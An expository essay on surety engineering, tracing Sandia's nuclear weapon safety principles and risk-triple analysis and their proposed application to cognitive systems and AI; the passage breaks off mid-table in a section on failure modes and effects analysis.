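# Surety Methods for AI and Other Cognitive Systems: Reducing Risks and Ranking Them

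## What surety, risk and cognitive systems mean

Surety is an engineering discipline for systems that could do great harm by failing or by working at the wrong moment. Engineers at the United States Department of Energy's Sandia National Laboratories developed it for nuclear weapons. A nuclear weapon must work when the proper authority gives the order, and it must do nothing dangerous in a crash, in a fire or if it is stolen. In 2006 and 2008, a small group from Sandia and the University of New Mexico tried applying surety to very different technologies, which they called cognitive systems. These included brain implants, computer models of individual people and machines that make their own decisions.

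### Surety and its parts

Sandia National Laboratories' *What is Surety*, a brochure from the late 1990s, defines surety as a level of confidence, based on tests and analysis, that a system will do exactly what its designers planned in both expected and unexpected circumstances. The brochure pairs each attribute of surety with a kind of environment: reliability with normal environments (intended use), safety with abnormal ones (such as accidents and natural disasters), and security and use control with malevolent or "hostile" ones, where somebody attacks the system or tries to use it without permission. Because a system can fail in many more ways than it can work as intended, engineers have to study failures that ordinary practice would dismiss as too unlikely to matter.

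*Investigating Surety Methodologies for Cognitive Systems* (Peercy, Shaneyfelt and colleagues, 2006) gives a longer list of six areas. The first is safety, with four design principles from weapons work (isolation, independence, inoperability and incompatibility). For reliability, engineers collect data on how parts fail. They use failure modes and effects analysis to trace what would happen if a part broke, and fault trees to work back from an unwanted event to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Security and use control rely on encryption, locks, activity records and mechanisms that disable a system when an intruder gets in.

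Human factors engineering fits equipment and procedures to their users, so that people have fewer chances to make mistakes. Sandia defines quality unusually, as "the management of vulnerabilities to a targeted risk". Surveillance means watching a system in service, finding the root causes of its faults and managing its upgrades.

The list varies somewhat between sources. *A Surety Engineering Framework to Reduce Cognitive Systems Risks* (Peercy, Shaneyfelt and colleagues, 2008) has no separate heading for quality and adds one for ethical, legal and societal factors. Even the 2006 glossary allows for "non-technical" surety through organisational structure and social checks and balances. If surety is broad enough to include every sensible precaution, the claim that it reduces risk is close to a truism, and nobody can test it.

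Outside Sandia, engineers more often speak of assurance, meaning the evidence and argument that justify confidence in a system. The two terms overlap and differ mostly in emphasis, and the 2006 study describes surety methods as providing assurance. Assurance work may deal with a single property, such as the security of a piece of software. Surety joins safety, reliability and control in one discipline, which is useful because they can conflict, as when a lock that keeps out a thief also keeps out the owner.

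### Reducing a risk, showing it, and accepting the rest

In 2006, Peercy and colleagues asked whether surety could reduce risk enough for people to consider a cognitive system acceptable, with its use validated for specific applications. Their question combines three tasks, and the example of a brain implant helps distinguish them.

At a 2006 workshop in Santa Fe, people who worked on cognitive systems worried that an implant might degrade, cause an infection or be open to tampering. One suggested remedy was an on/off switch. The switch is a mitigation, a measure that lowers the likelihood or the consequences of a harmful scenario. Testing whether it still works after five years in living tissue produces evidence but doesn't change the device, so a heavily tested switch isn't necessarily more effective than an untested one. Infection remains possible even if the switch works, and the switch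 may fail. Both possibilities are part of the residual risk, which is the risk left once the mitigations are in place. Whether a patient should accept that risk depends on what the implant does for her and what other treatments she could have.

The classic argument about when a risk is acceptable comes from Kaplan and Garrick (1981). In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, they argued that safeguards can make a risk as small as we like but never eliminate it, so some risk always remains to be accepted or refused. They also held that no risk is acceptable in isolation. A rational person takes a risk only for the benefits that come with it, and the same risk becomes unacceptable if another option offers the same benefit more safely, or if a small expense would reduce it. On this view, deciding whether a risk is acceptable requires comparing the costs, benefits and risks of the available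 options, and a laboratory test can supply only part of the information needed. Peercy and colleagues set a similar limit in 2006 when they left the fair distribution of a technology's benefits and burdens to public policy and democratic decision.

The distinction between reducing a risk and learning about it is less clear. Kaplan and Garrick count awareness as a safeguard, since a driver who knows about a hole around the corner is in less danger than one who doesn't. But evidence lowers risk this way only if somebody acts on it.

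### The risk triple

Kaplan and Garrick define risk by three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each answer is a "triplet" of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*, and the risk is the whole set of them:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

Peercy and colleagues adopted this risk triple as their formal definition of risk in 2006. It differs from the common formula of probability times consequence. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a textbook chapter, describes that product as the expected loss, often measured in money per year, and treats the triple as more general.

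Suppose a factory uses a software model of its best engineer to advise the night shift. The managers think three things could go wrong in a year and, for simplicity, assume that at most one will.

| Scenario | Probability | Loss | Probability × loss | Probability of losing at least this much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad advice spoils a batch | 10% | $20,000 | $2,000 | 11.1% |
| A competitor steals the model | 1% | $500,000 | $5,000 | 1.1% |
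| Bad advice causes a serious accident | 0.1% | $10,000,000 | $10,000 | 0.1% |

The fourth column adds up to an expected loss of $17,000 a year. The last column comes from sorting the scenarios by size of loss and adding up their probabilities from the bottom: 0.1%, then 0.1% + 1%, then 0.1% + 1% + 10%. These totals form a descending staircase when plotted against the loss. Kaplan and Garrick smooth the staircase into a "risk curve".

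Now suppose the managers install an automatic cut-off. It halves the chance of the accident, but it sometimes stops production needlessly. Each stoppage costs $20,000, and the chance of a loss of that size rises from 10% to 35%.

| | Without the cut-off | With the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss in a year | $17,000 | $17,000 |
| Probability of losing at least $20,000 | 11.1% | 36.05% |
| Probability of losing at least $500,000 | 1.1% | 1.05% |
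| Probability of losing at least $10,000,000 | 0.1% | 0.05% |

The cut-off leaves the expected loss unchanged but alters the curve, replacing a rare catastrophe with frequent nuisances. A small firm that could not survive a $10 million loss would probably want the cut-off, while a large insured firm might do without it. The two curves cross, and Kaplan and Garrick point out that when this happens the risks are clearly different, but we cannot readily call one bigger.

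Kaplan and Garrick also account for uncertainty in the probabilities themselves. The factory can count spoiled batches, but it has never had the accident, so the figure of 0.1% is a judgement, and 0.5% might be just as defensible. At 0.5%, the expected loss would be $57,000 instead of $17,000, and most of it would come from the accident, whose probability the managers know least about. Kaplan and Garrick's fuller definition therefore replaces each probability with a range of possible frequencies and the analyst's confidence in each. The risk then becomes a family of curves. From these, an analyst can read, for example, an upper limit that she is 90% confident the true frequency of large losses does not exceed.

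Probability in this scheme measures a state of knowledge. Kaplan and Garrick define its scale using a basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. A probability of 0.632 is the confidence you would have of drawing number 632 or lower. This allows analysts to give probabilities to events that have never happened, but it also makes risk relative to the observer. If there is a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox and he doesn't know it, he sees no risk in reaching inside, while anyone who knows about the snake does. Kaplan and Garrick answer that two rational people with the same evidence must arrive at the same figures. That may be true, but people seldom have the same evidence about a young technology.

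A list of scenarios can also leave out some that nobody has thought of. Critics raised this objection to the Reactor Safety Study, a large American estimate of nuclear accident risks from 1975, because any list is finite and the real possibilities are not. Kaplan and Garrick add a category called "other" and estimate its frequency with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. The evidence is that nothing in the category has happened so far, which is useful for a fleet of reactors with many years of operation but much less so for a new kind of machine. Surety engineers deal with the same ignorance differently. Chris Forsythe, a cognitive psychologist at Sandia, described surety in a Sandia National Laboratories article as assuring that weapons are safe, secure and reliable "without precisely characterizing all possible threats". The hope is that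 a sound design will hold up against dangers missing from the list. This is attractive, but it makes the resulting drop in risk hard to quantify.

### Vulnerability, threat and consequence

Security specialists break a scenario into smaller parts. In the 2006 glossary, risk involves an asset that somebody could lose, a vulnerability (inadequate protection of the asset) and a threat that could exploit the vulnerability. The consequence is what follows if the threat does exploit it. One focus group participant in the study insisted that "Risks only make sense in the presence of a threat model" and warned that without one the discussion would be merely philosophical.

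An example from a 2006 military workshop at West Point shows why threat, vulnerability and consequence need separate names. The ethics group there considered a computer profile of how a particular commander thinks. Keeping the profile on a poorly protected machine is a vulnerability, and an enemy who wants it is a threat. The consequence, as the group saw it, is that the enemy could predict the commander's actions or mislead him more easily. Encryption addresses the vulnerability but not the threat. Storing less detail in the profile would limit the consequence even if the enemy stole it. In the risk triple, the theft is the scenario, and the threat and the vulnerability together determine how likely it is.

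### What counts as a cognitive system

The 2006 definition of cognitive systems covered technologies with one or more "plausible computational models of human cognitive processes" as an essential component. In 2008 Peercy and colleagues dropped the word "computational" so that systems that were wholly or partly biological could also qualify. They considered a model "plausible" if it realistically represented at least some part of human thinking and had support from psychology or neuroscience. Their examples include neural implants, brain scans to detect lies, drugs to sharpen attention, models that stand in for an individual expert, and robots.

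*Operations System Safety Philosophy Incorporating Cognitive Systems Technologies* (Forsythe, 2005) contrasted Sandia's cognitive systems programme with most AI of the time. Sandia wanted to model specific people rather than encode generalised rules as expert systems did, and to augment people rather than replace them. It aimed for 90% agreement between a model and the person it represented. One prototype was a car that recognised when its driver was busy and held back distracting information. Sandia trained it on about 24 hours of real driving that people had labelled by situation. Forsythe reported that it identified the situation correctly 94% of the time, against 35% for a neural network. These are the developer's own figures from a slide presentation, and they mostly show how different the programme was from later learning systems.

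One focus-group participant complained that people had used "cognitive" so broadly that it no longer meant anything, and the authors concluded in 2006 that the field lacked a clear framework of definitions. The definition also fits present-day AI awkwardly. A large neural network may learn and act without containing any plausible model of human thought, and worries about infection or removing an implant do not apply to it.

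The concerns about autonomy do carry over to AI. In 2008 Peercy and colleagues wrote about models that keep learning and machines that make independent decisions and act as free agents. They asked who would be legally and morally responsible for those decisions, and what testing could establish that the machines were reliable. Both questions apply whether or not the machine thinks like a person. Shaneyfelt, who helped lead both studies, later applied the approach directly to AI with two Sandia colleagues, Feddema and James, in *A Surety Engineering Framework and Process*, which addresses technical risks together with ethical, legal and societal ones.

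### A spectrum of unlike risks

Peercy and colleagues used the term "risk spectrum" for the different risks that one technology poses, set side by side for comparison. Theirs had eleven entries, including unreliable equipment, loss of privacy, unequal access and religious objections. The word "spectrum" is a little misleading, because these risks do not fall in order along a single scale, as the colours of light do by wavelength.

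Kaplan and Garrick's method can represent different kinds of harm separately. Where an accident could both kill people and destroy property, they treated damage as two-dimensional, so the risk curve became a surface. In a study of trains carrying spent nuclear fuel, they tabulated the probability that at least a given number of people would receive at least a given dose of radiation. But to rank risks, an analyst has to convert each one into a single number with a utility function, a rule for how much each level of damage matters. Kaplan and Garrick warned that this loses a great deal of information, and they wondered whether decision-makers should instead compare the curves for two designs and ask whether the safer one is worth its extra cost.

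Using surety for machines that learn and act therefore raises two questions. The first is whether its methods lower the risks of such systems, and by how much. The second is how to compare risks as different as a mechanical fault, a stolen profile and a widening gap between rich and poor well enough to decide which to reduce first.

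## Safety principles from nuclear weapons, 1960s to 1980s

Sandia National Laboratories sums up the double demand on a nuclear weapon, to work when the president authorises it and never otherwise, as "always/never".

The two halves conflict, because a switch that keeps stray current away from the detonators could also stick when the crew wants the weapon to fire. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* says the Army resisted extra switches on missile warheads in the late 1950s for this reason. Safety also adds delay. A weapon in pieces is very safe, but it is little use to a commander who expects only minutes of warning.

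Crews kept the nuclear material for the earliest bombs in a separate capsule and put it into the bomb shortly before use, often in flight. Without its capsule, a bomb could burn or blow up in a crash but could not cause a nuclear explosion. Loading the capsule was slow, and Wolfgang (2012) points out in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* that nobody could load one into a warhead on a flying missile. In the late 1950s, designers began sealing the nuclear material inside the weapon at the factory.

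From then on, safety depended on switches. Small motors running on the aircraft's 28-volt supply turned many of them, so a loose wire in a crash could arm the bomb just as the crew would. Other switches closed when they sensed the acceleration or air pressure of a real attack, but a bomb that falls from an aircraft breaking up in flight goes through much the same conditions as one dropped on purpose.

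### Putting a number on "never"

No engineer could promise that a fully assembled weapon carried no risk. A 1959 Sandia study, included in the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), called nuclear safety "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages". The military then had to decide how much risk to accept. Weaver describes one early study that assumed the public would tolerate accidental nuclear explosions about as often as major natural disasters. The study recommended limiting the annual probability of an accidental explosion to one in 100,000 for hydrogen bombs and one in 125 for atomic bombs.

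By the late 1960s, agencies were quoting probabilities they could not compare. Some calculated the chance of a detonation given that an accident had happened, while others multiplied this by the chance of the accident. A figure might refer to one weapon or the whole stockpile, and to one year or a weapon's lifetime.

In a letter of 14 March 1968, Carl Walske, who chaired the committee that set requirements for nuclear weapons, set limits on the probability of a premature nuclear detonation. *Turning Point* (Ullrich, 2017) reproduces the letter. In normal storage and operation, the probability must not exceed one in a billion over a bomb's lifetime. In abnormal environments, it must not exceed one in a million for each accident or exposure. Both limits apply before the bomb receives its "pre-arm" signal, the first step towards deliberate use. After that signal, Walske allowed up to one chance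 in 1,000 of a premature detonation that would endanger the aircraft delivering the bomb.

Walske required full reliability only in normal environments. His accident limit assumes that a crash or fire has already happened, so nobody can meet it by arguing that crashes are rare.

Experience could not show whether a weapon met these limits. *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* (Plummer and Greenwood, 1998) reports that American nuclear weapons were involved in 32 accidents between 1950 and 1980, none of which caused a nuclear detonation. If we treat each accident as an independent trial, we can say with 95% confidence only that the chance of detonation per accident was below about 9%. Walske's limit is roughly 90,000 times stricter. The evidence is weaker still because some of the weapons had no nuclear capsule inside.

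Calculation had not solved the problem either. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) dates the laboratory's adoption of fault trees to the mid-1960s, but these and other models depended on guesses about how damaged parts would behave. Analysts assumed, for instance, that solder would melt in a fire and break the circuit, or that a short circuit would disable the weapon. When a new safety department at Sandia burned and crushed real components, some circuit boards melted and made new connections, and wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch. Plummer and Greenwood argue that engineers had been relying on "charred insulation or melted solder" to keep the weapon safe in an accident.

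The department proposed that weapons include parts whose failures engineers could predict. The resulting design approach, Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety, relies on isolation, incompatibility and inoperability, with independence as a supporting principle.

### Following a signal through the weapon

**Isolation** means keeping energy away from the parts that could set off a detonation. Engineers seal these parts inside a metal barrier, creating an "exclusion region". The barrier must keep out electricity and other energy at any level that could produce a nuclear explosion larger than four pounds of TNT. A perfect barrier would make the weapon perfectly safe but unusable, so designers have to leave an opening for energy, which the other principles protect.

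The gate in the barrier is a "strong link", a rugged mechanical switch that blocks the path until it receives the right instruction. **Incompatibility** means choosing an instruction that an accident is extremely unlikely to produce. A steady 28 volts is a bad choice because wiring throughout the aircraft carries that voltage. Sandia's engineers chose a "unique signal", a long sequence of two kinds of pulse, called A and B here.

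*The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons* (Mueller, Spray and Cooper, 1992) compares the sequence to a maze with no way back. At each step the strong link accepts either A or B, according to a pattern cut into steel teeth. A correct pulse moves the mechanism forward one step, and any wrong pulse locks it in the safe position. The pattern often has 24 steps, so a source of random pulses would have about one chance in 16.8 million (2^24) of opening the switch before locking it.

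Accidents are not random, however, since a damaged wire might repeat the same pulse or alternate in a regular rhythm. Mueller and colleagues wanted patterns that such sources would be even less likely to produce than pure chance. They also required the pulses to arrive one at a time, with no copy of the full sequence stored in the electronics along the way. A fault in the aircraft's wiring could then produce any number of stray pulses, but it could not release the whole pattern at once. Engineers can therefore concentrate on the two devices that send and receive the signal, without having to prove how every cable and computer between the crew and the bomb would behave in a fire.

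When a crew has a valid order, an operator enters the sequence, the pulses travel to the weapon, and the strong link advances until it opens. In Wolfgang's simplified example, the signals must pass an ordinary safety switch and then two strong links in a row. Electrical energy can then enter the exclusion region and charge a capacitor, which stores the electricity for firing the detonators.

If the weapon is in burning jet fuel, the strong links stay shut at first, but any metal barrier fails if a fire is hot enough and lasts long enough. **Inoperability** means that an essential part, the "weak link", fails first, so the weapon can no longer work by the time the strong links fail. The capacitor often serves as a weak link because its materials melt at a fairly low temperature and the detonators cannot fire without it. Wolfgang calls this a "thermal race" and compares it to an ice cream bar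 melting beside a steel padlock.

The weak link can be relied on to fail before the strong link only if both are exposed to the same heat. Plummer and Greenwood acknowledge that in the first generation of these devices, developed in the early 1970s, the capacitor that served as the weak link was not always close to the strong link, so a local hot spot could damage the strong link while the capacitor still worked. Designers also worried about accidents that exposed the cables running to the detonators, since current could enter there and bypass the strong links. One later design addressed this by keeping a small explosive pellet, which also served as the weak link, out of line with the detonator until the right signal moved it into place.

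**Independence** provides the very small numbers. Engineers would need about 3,000 failure-free tests to show with 95% confidence that a device fails less than once in 1,000 times. To show one in a million they would need about three million, far more devices than the weapons programme would ever build. They therefore combine two safety subsystems, each with a failure probability of at most one in 1,000:

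1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

A third subsystem, used in normal conditions, brings the figure to one in a billion. Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the subsystems fail independently, so a claim of one in a million rests partly on measurement and partly on an argument for independence. If a single cause defeated both of the first two subsystems in one accident out of 10,000, the overall risk would be about 100 times Walske's limit, however good each device was by itself. Designers try to avoid this by using different mechanisms for the two strong links. Plummer and Greenwood concede that giving each strong link its own weak link would also be desirable, but say there is sometimes not enough space.

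### Coded locks

These principles protect against accidents, but not against an insider who can send the correct signal. The pattern of a unique signal is usually unclassified, because secrecy is needed to stop people, not accidents such as fires.

The main device for preventing unauthorized arming is the permissive action link, an electronic lock that opens only with the right codes. According to Nuclear Weapon Archive, an online reference work, it began replacing mechanical combination locks in the early 1960s. Two people must enter different codes at almost the same time, so no one can arm a weapon alone. The authorities change the codes regularly.

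The two kinds of protection also have different histories. Elliott, in a paper from MIT, traces several safety features to the severe accidents of the 1960s, but most control systems to political worries, including concern about weapons placed in countries that might become unstable. In October 1961, a Sandia report recommended both coded controls and a rule that nobody should have access to a weapon alone, according to the National Security Archive (2022), which publishes declassified government documents.

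Use control also faces the always/never conflict. For a long time, the Navy wanted its shipboard weapons to have a removable part that the local commander would keep until it was time to fire. This was unacceptable for submarine missiles because it would delay a launch. A lock on the warhead also doesn't prevent someone from launching the missile. One safety review found that a knowledgeable crew member could launch a Polaris missile by tampering with the shielding around its launch circuits. The Navy eventually had to spend millions of dollars changing its equipment and procedures.

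### Goldsboro and the accident record

On 24 January 1961, a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs of about four megatons each. As the aircraft came apart, it pulled on the cords that the crew would have used to remove the safety pins, and both bombs began the sequence that leads to detonation.

The first bomb behaved almost as if the crew had released it on purpose. Its generator supplied power, its parachute opened and several arming devices operated. Parker Jones, a Sandia engineer, reviewed the accident in 1969 and counted four safety mechanisms. According to the Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013), one did not work in the air and the break-up had defeated two others. The fourth, a low-voltage switch in the "safe" position, did not fail.

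The second bomb fell without its parachute, so its arming sequence did not go as far. When it hit the ground, the shock turned its switch to "armed" and damaged the electrical contacts that a detonation would have needed. A crash could thus arm the same type of switch that had saved the first bomb. Jones also found cases in which shorted wires or human error had left the switch armed during ordinary flights.

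Engineers were already removing the cords, and the investigators asked for faster work on all bombs of this family that flew on airborne alert, the practice of keeping armed bombers in the air. Sandia also developed a separate cockpit switch that required a second crew member to confirm that the crew intended to release a bomb. Designers took longer to add the unique signal, a more fundamental change. Donnell (2011), in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*, explains that a deliberate drop and an accidental one look alike to a sensor, so designers needed the signal to show that a human being meant to use the weapon.

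An accident at Bunker Hill air base in Indiana in 1964 also persuaded engineers that they needed a design that would fail safely in any accident, because they could not list every accident in advance. A bomber slid off an icy taxiway and caught fire, exposing its five weapons to extreme cold and then intense heat. The designers had not planned for that combination.

The bombs that fell at Palomares in Spain (1966) and burned at Thule in Greenland (1968) did not cause nuclear explosions either, but both accidents spread radioactive material over a wide area. At Palomares, the conventional explosives in two bombs went off, and the United States removed about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation. The United States ended airborne alert the day after the Thule crash, which removed the risks of constantly flying armed bombers.

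The absence of an accidental nuclear detonation is only limited evidence that surety works, though it is sometimes offered as proof. Most of the famous accidents happened before strong links existed, and in 1990 only half the stockpile had the new safety design. Luck, older switches and the end of airborne alert must account for a good part of the record. Physical tests, computer models and the known properties of their materials provide better evidence for strong links and weak links.

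The rollout was slow partly because new parts were expensive and older weapons had little space for them. Officials could also point out that there had been no accidental nuclear explosion. In 1974 Sandia told the government that seven types of air-delivered weapon needed to be retired or modified. According to Stevens, the government responded with "mostly delaying actions". When Sandia's engineers showed defence officials a board of burned components, the officials took it as an attack on their management and reacted angrily.

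### Whether safeguards can cause accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow gave a general reason to distrust systems of this kind. He considered systems whose parts interact in ways that operators cannot easily foresee and that are also "tightly coupled", meaning that one step follows another so quickly that people have little time to stop a fault from spreading. Perrow argued that small failures in such a system will sooner or later combine into a serious accident, even if everybody is competent and careful. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add more parts and connections.

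One of his examples was the Fermi reactor near Detroit. In 1966, a piece of metal that engineers had added as a safety measure came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

The political scientist Scott Sagan applied this argument to nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The bomber that crashed at Thule had been watching an early-warning radar there, so that commanders could tell a communications failure from a Soviet attack. If one of its bombs had exploded, it might have destroyed both the radar and the bomber, and commanders in America could have mistaken this for a Soviet attack. Sagan also argued that military organisations have reasons to hide their mistakes, which makes those mistakes harder to learn from.

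Sandia's history contains similar cases. In the 1980s, the Army planned computerised launch exercises for its Pershing II missile, partly to reduce human error, with a countdown that stopped one second before take-off. Stevens, who had worked on weapon safety for decades, thought this created a new risk of an uncontrolled launch and formally objected. The solution was to add a device to the missile's first stage that needed a coded signal. In 1961 he had noticed a similar problem with training manuals, which helped crews handle weapons correctly but could also teach a malicious person how the weapons worked.

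Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, were more hopeful than Perrow. They studied organisations that had run dangerous operations with very few serious accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres. They found leaders who put safety first, staff who trained constantly and checked each other's work, and low-ranking people who could stop an operation if they saw a problem. They argued that redundancy and a strong safety culture can make a hazardous system much more reliable than Perrow's theory implies.

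This is good evidence that organisation matters, but it applies only partly to nuclear weapons. A carrier crew launches and lands aircraft constantly and learns from many small mistakes, but nobody can learn to prevent accidental nuclear detonations by trial and error. The officials who resented the burned components also fell short of the culture that the Berkeley group described.

The weapon designers' better answer to Perrow is that their approach makes the safety-critical part of the system simpler. Strong links and weak links reduce the number of components on which safety depends, and they need no computer or operator to make a quick decision during a fire. This weakens Perrow's objection as it applies to the hardware inside the bomb, but much less as it applies to the organisation around it. No strong link could have prevented the 2007 incident in which the Air Force mistakenly flew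 six nuclear-armed cruise missiles between two bases and left them unguarded for hours.

### Why the approach suited these weapons

Sandia's engineers had three advantages. They were working with well-understood physics, a fixed design and a clear idea of what counted as safe.

Physics lets engineers make predictions about accidents that have never happened. A material melts at the same temperature in a fire nobody imagined as in one engineers planned for. Donnell requires weak links to depend on such basic properties because no number of destructive tests could cover every possible accident. Sandia National Laboratories counts reliance on natural laws as its highest level of surety. It places modern weapons at that level, one above older weapons that relied more on engineered safety systems.

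Because the design is fixed, evidence about a component remains relevant for years. The pattern in a strong link's steel teeth, for example, does not change with use. Engineers identify the parts that matter for safety, restrict changes to them, and keep checking weapons from the stockpile for ageing. A separate safety group reviews each design and lists its departures from the principles. Even so, people can lose the reasoning behind a design. Weaver describes how engineers who began work on a refurbished warhead in the mid-2000s, after a long gap in new designs, had to find out why their predecessors had made certain choices.

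Finally, a nuclear weapon has an easily defined safe state, in which it cannot produce a nuclear explosion. The military no longer needs the weapon to work after an accident, so a weak link can permanently disable it. Preventing a nuclear explosion does not prevent every kind of harm, as the contaminated soil at Palomares showed, but it gives engineers a definite goal. A safe state is harder to define for an airliner in flight, because shutting everything down would make it crash.

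## Surety as a general method, 1990s to 2006

In February 1994, Sandia began a project called High Consequence System Surety to turn its weapons practice into a procedure that engineers could use on other dangerous systems. *High Consequence System Surety* (Randall, 1994) describes an early version of the procedure. The team wanted to cover safety, security, control, reliability and quality together, because specialists in one of these areas can easily miss its effects on the others. The team planned to try the procedure first on a robot that would handle nuclear weapon components at the Pantex plant in Texas.

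"High consequence" could describe events other than a nuclear explosion. Randall thought a manufacturer of silicon wafers might care just as much about losing an expensive batch.

### From requirements to trade-offs

Randall illustrates the procedure with an imaginary credit card that contains a microprocessor. The team first decides where the system ends. The system could be the card alone, or include the card reader, the building and even the post that delivers the card. A wider boundary adds more ways to fail, such as theft from a letterbox.

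Designers and surety specialists then agree on the requirements. The designers already want the card to hold 2,000 bytes of data and last two years. The specialists add that it must ask for a PIN and stop working after ten wrong attempts. The team puts the requirements and the five areas of surety in a grid, and fills each cell with a way of meeting the requirement or a reason none is needed. This makes it harder to overlook something.

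Analysis of the imaginary card shows that a thief has a good chance of guessing the PIN, because people choose simple ones. The team therefore cuts the number of attempts allowed from ten to three. If customers chose four-digit PINs at random, the lower limit would reduce a thief's chance from 10 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000. It would help much less against a thief who has stolen the whole wallet and tries the owner's birthday first.

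The team also duplicates the hardware and software that count the attempts, which makes the count more dependable but adds parts that can break. At this stage, engineers look at all five areas together. Randall's team considered this a key step because it shows where safety and reliability conflict, as they do in a weapon. Engineers can calculate the effects of different designs, but the procedure has no rule for how much reliability to give up for safety. The customer has to decide that, and people from outside the team review the work.

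Randall wrote before the team had tried the procedure on the Pantex robot, so his paper is a plan and offers no evidence that the procedure reduces risk.

### The four levels

In 1998, Pace VanDevender of Sandia National Laboratories wrote a 17-page white paper that condensed the laboratory's practice into eight engineering approaches and four levels of surety. Sandia presented the levels to a wider audience in its 1999 brochure.

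| Level | Description in the brochure | Where the confidence comes from | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | "Works sufficiently as expected" | Ordinary design, with warranties, insurance or replacement when something fails | Most manufactured goods |
| II | "Proactive human intervention" | Trained people who adapt when circumstances change | Commercial flying, most military operations |
| III | "Positive measures from science and engineering" | Built-in safeguards that keep the system working or make it fail gracefully | Automatic cooling in a reactor, older nuclear weapons |
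| IV | "Laws of nature and mathematics" | Physical or mathematical principles, as far as possible | Modern nuclear weapons |

Risks with higher consequences require higher levels. For a factory crane, Level I might mean that the owner repairs it when it breaks. At Level II, a trained operator would watch the load, and at Level III, an automatic switch would stop the crane before the load reached the workers. Level IV might be a rail that ends well short of the area where people work, so the crane cannot get there even if the operator and the switch both fail.

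Sandia Technology's *Confidence by Design* (1999) calls the four levels reactive, proactive, preventative and fundamental. It puts seatbelts and airbags at Level III because manufacturers now design them into the whole car.

The levels classify kinds of protection and do not measure how much risk remains. Commercial flying is only at Level II, yet the brochure calls American air transport the safest in the world. The rule also considers only consequences, whereas the risk triple includes likelihood. Ignoring likelihood makes some sense when nobody knows it, but could lead to heavy spending on unlikely dangers.

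The rule is harder to apply to software. According to the brochure, Sandia kept software out of every safety-critical part of its weapons because engineers' ability to certify large programs lagged far behind the programs' growing complexity. A designer who cannot leave software out may therefore need Level IV protection and have no way to provide it.

Sandia tested the appeal of these ideas at a workshop in Washington on 23 September 1998. Of the participants from outside Sandia, 78% strongly favoured developing the method further and 3% saw little point in it, according to the Sandia Lab News article *Sandia Washington workshop participants say 'surety' message needs refining, but idea sound*. People from aviation, software and school security were generally enthusiastic. Some groups doubted that surety could add much to nuclear reactor operations, where engineers had worked on the same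 problems for decades. VanDevender concluded that the eight approaches were too complicated for a one-day workshop and that Sandia should keep them in-house for a while and write a textbook.

The votes measure interest in the method but don't show whether it works. Sandia had some results from a high school in Belen, New Mexico, where it installed cameras, sensors and metal detectors and added a security guard. The laboratory reported 90% less vandalism and 75% fewer fights. Figures from one school cannot separate the effect of the equipment from that of the guard or anything else that changed at the time. Sandia Technology acknowledges that the programme cost more than most schools could afford.

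### How one mitigation affects another

Roxana Jansma, a member of the 1994 project team, also worked on a risk assessment method for computer systems. Jansma argued in *Risk-based assessment of the surety of information systems* (1995) that a computer system needs a balance of access control, integrity, utility, availability and safety.

*Toward a Risk-Based Approach to the Assessment of the Surety of Information Systems* (1995), by Wyss, Fletcher, Jansma and colleagues, explains the model behind the method. The model uses an influence diagram, a network in which an arrow from one event to another means that the first changes the probability of the second. The paper's example is a computer-controlled hoist. The analyst draws the hoist's normal operation (lift, move, set down), then adds possible disruptions, such as an unbalanced load or bad software. Finally, she adds mitigations, which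 are called "barriers" in the paper.

One barrier can address several dangers. For example, a checklist before each lift may reveal both damaged equipment and an unbalanced load. Several barriers can also address the same danger. An automatic position check and a person watching the hoist could each catch a wrongly typed destination. No barrier in the example directly addresses bad sensors, so the designer can either add one or knowingly accept the risk.

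To capture how barriers affect each other, the analyst estimates the probability of harm for every combination of them. Wyss and colleagues describe a building that could use badges, passwords and biometric checks. Here is a simpler version with invented numbers:

| Controls in use | Chance that an intruder gets in |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Badges only | 10% |
| Passwords only | 10% |
| Both, working independently | 2% |
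| Both, but staff write their passwords on their badges | 8% |

Badges and passwords each cut the risk from 50% to 10% when used alone. If staff write their passwords on their badges, anyone who steals a badge also gets the password, so using both controls cuts the risk only to 8%, rather than the 2% we would expect if they worked independently. Passwords then reduce the risk by 40 percentage points in a building with no other controls, but by only 2 points in one that already has badges. An analyst therefore can't look up a single figure for how effective passwords are.

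The hoist diagram has 17 events and barriers. If each has two possible states, there are 2^17, or 131,072, combinations, although many are impossible or too unlikely to matter. Wyss and colleagues proposed having a computer work through them to find which events contribute most to the risk and which improvements would reduce it most. They cared more about these findings than about the total risk, because people always question how reliable an estimate of the total is.

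The weakness is the number of estimates. Three barriers against one danger require eight probabilities, and ten would require 1,024. Analysts are unlikely to have data for most of these, so they must either guess the missing values or assume that some barriers don't interact.

The 1995 paper outlines the calculation but does not carry it out, and some of the software had yet to be written. By 1996, Jansma had described a set of tools and applied the method to example systems. *Understanding and managing risk in software systems*, by Fletcher, Jansma and colleagues, applies the method to the tools themselves and to a network firewall. These trials show that engineers can use the method on real software, but not that using it makes the software safer.

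### Failure modes and effects analysis

Engineers can look for gaps like the hoist's unprotected sensors with failure modes and effects analysis. They list the parts of a system, ask how each could fail, and follow the effects of each failure through the rest of the system. One row for the hoist might look like this:

| Part | Failure mode | Possible cause | Immediate effect | Effect on the system | Sign of failure | Safeguard |
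|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
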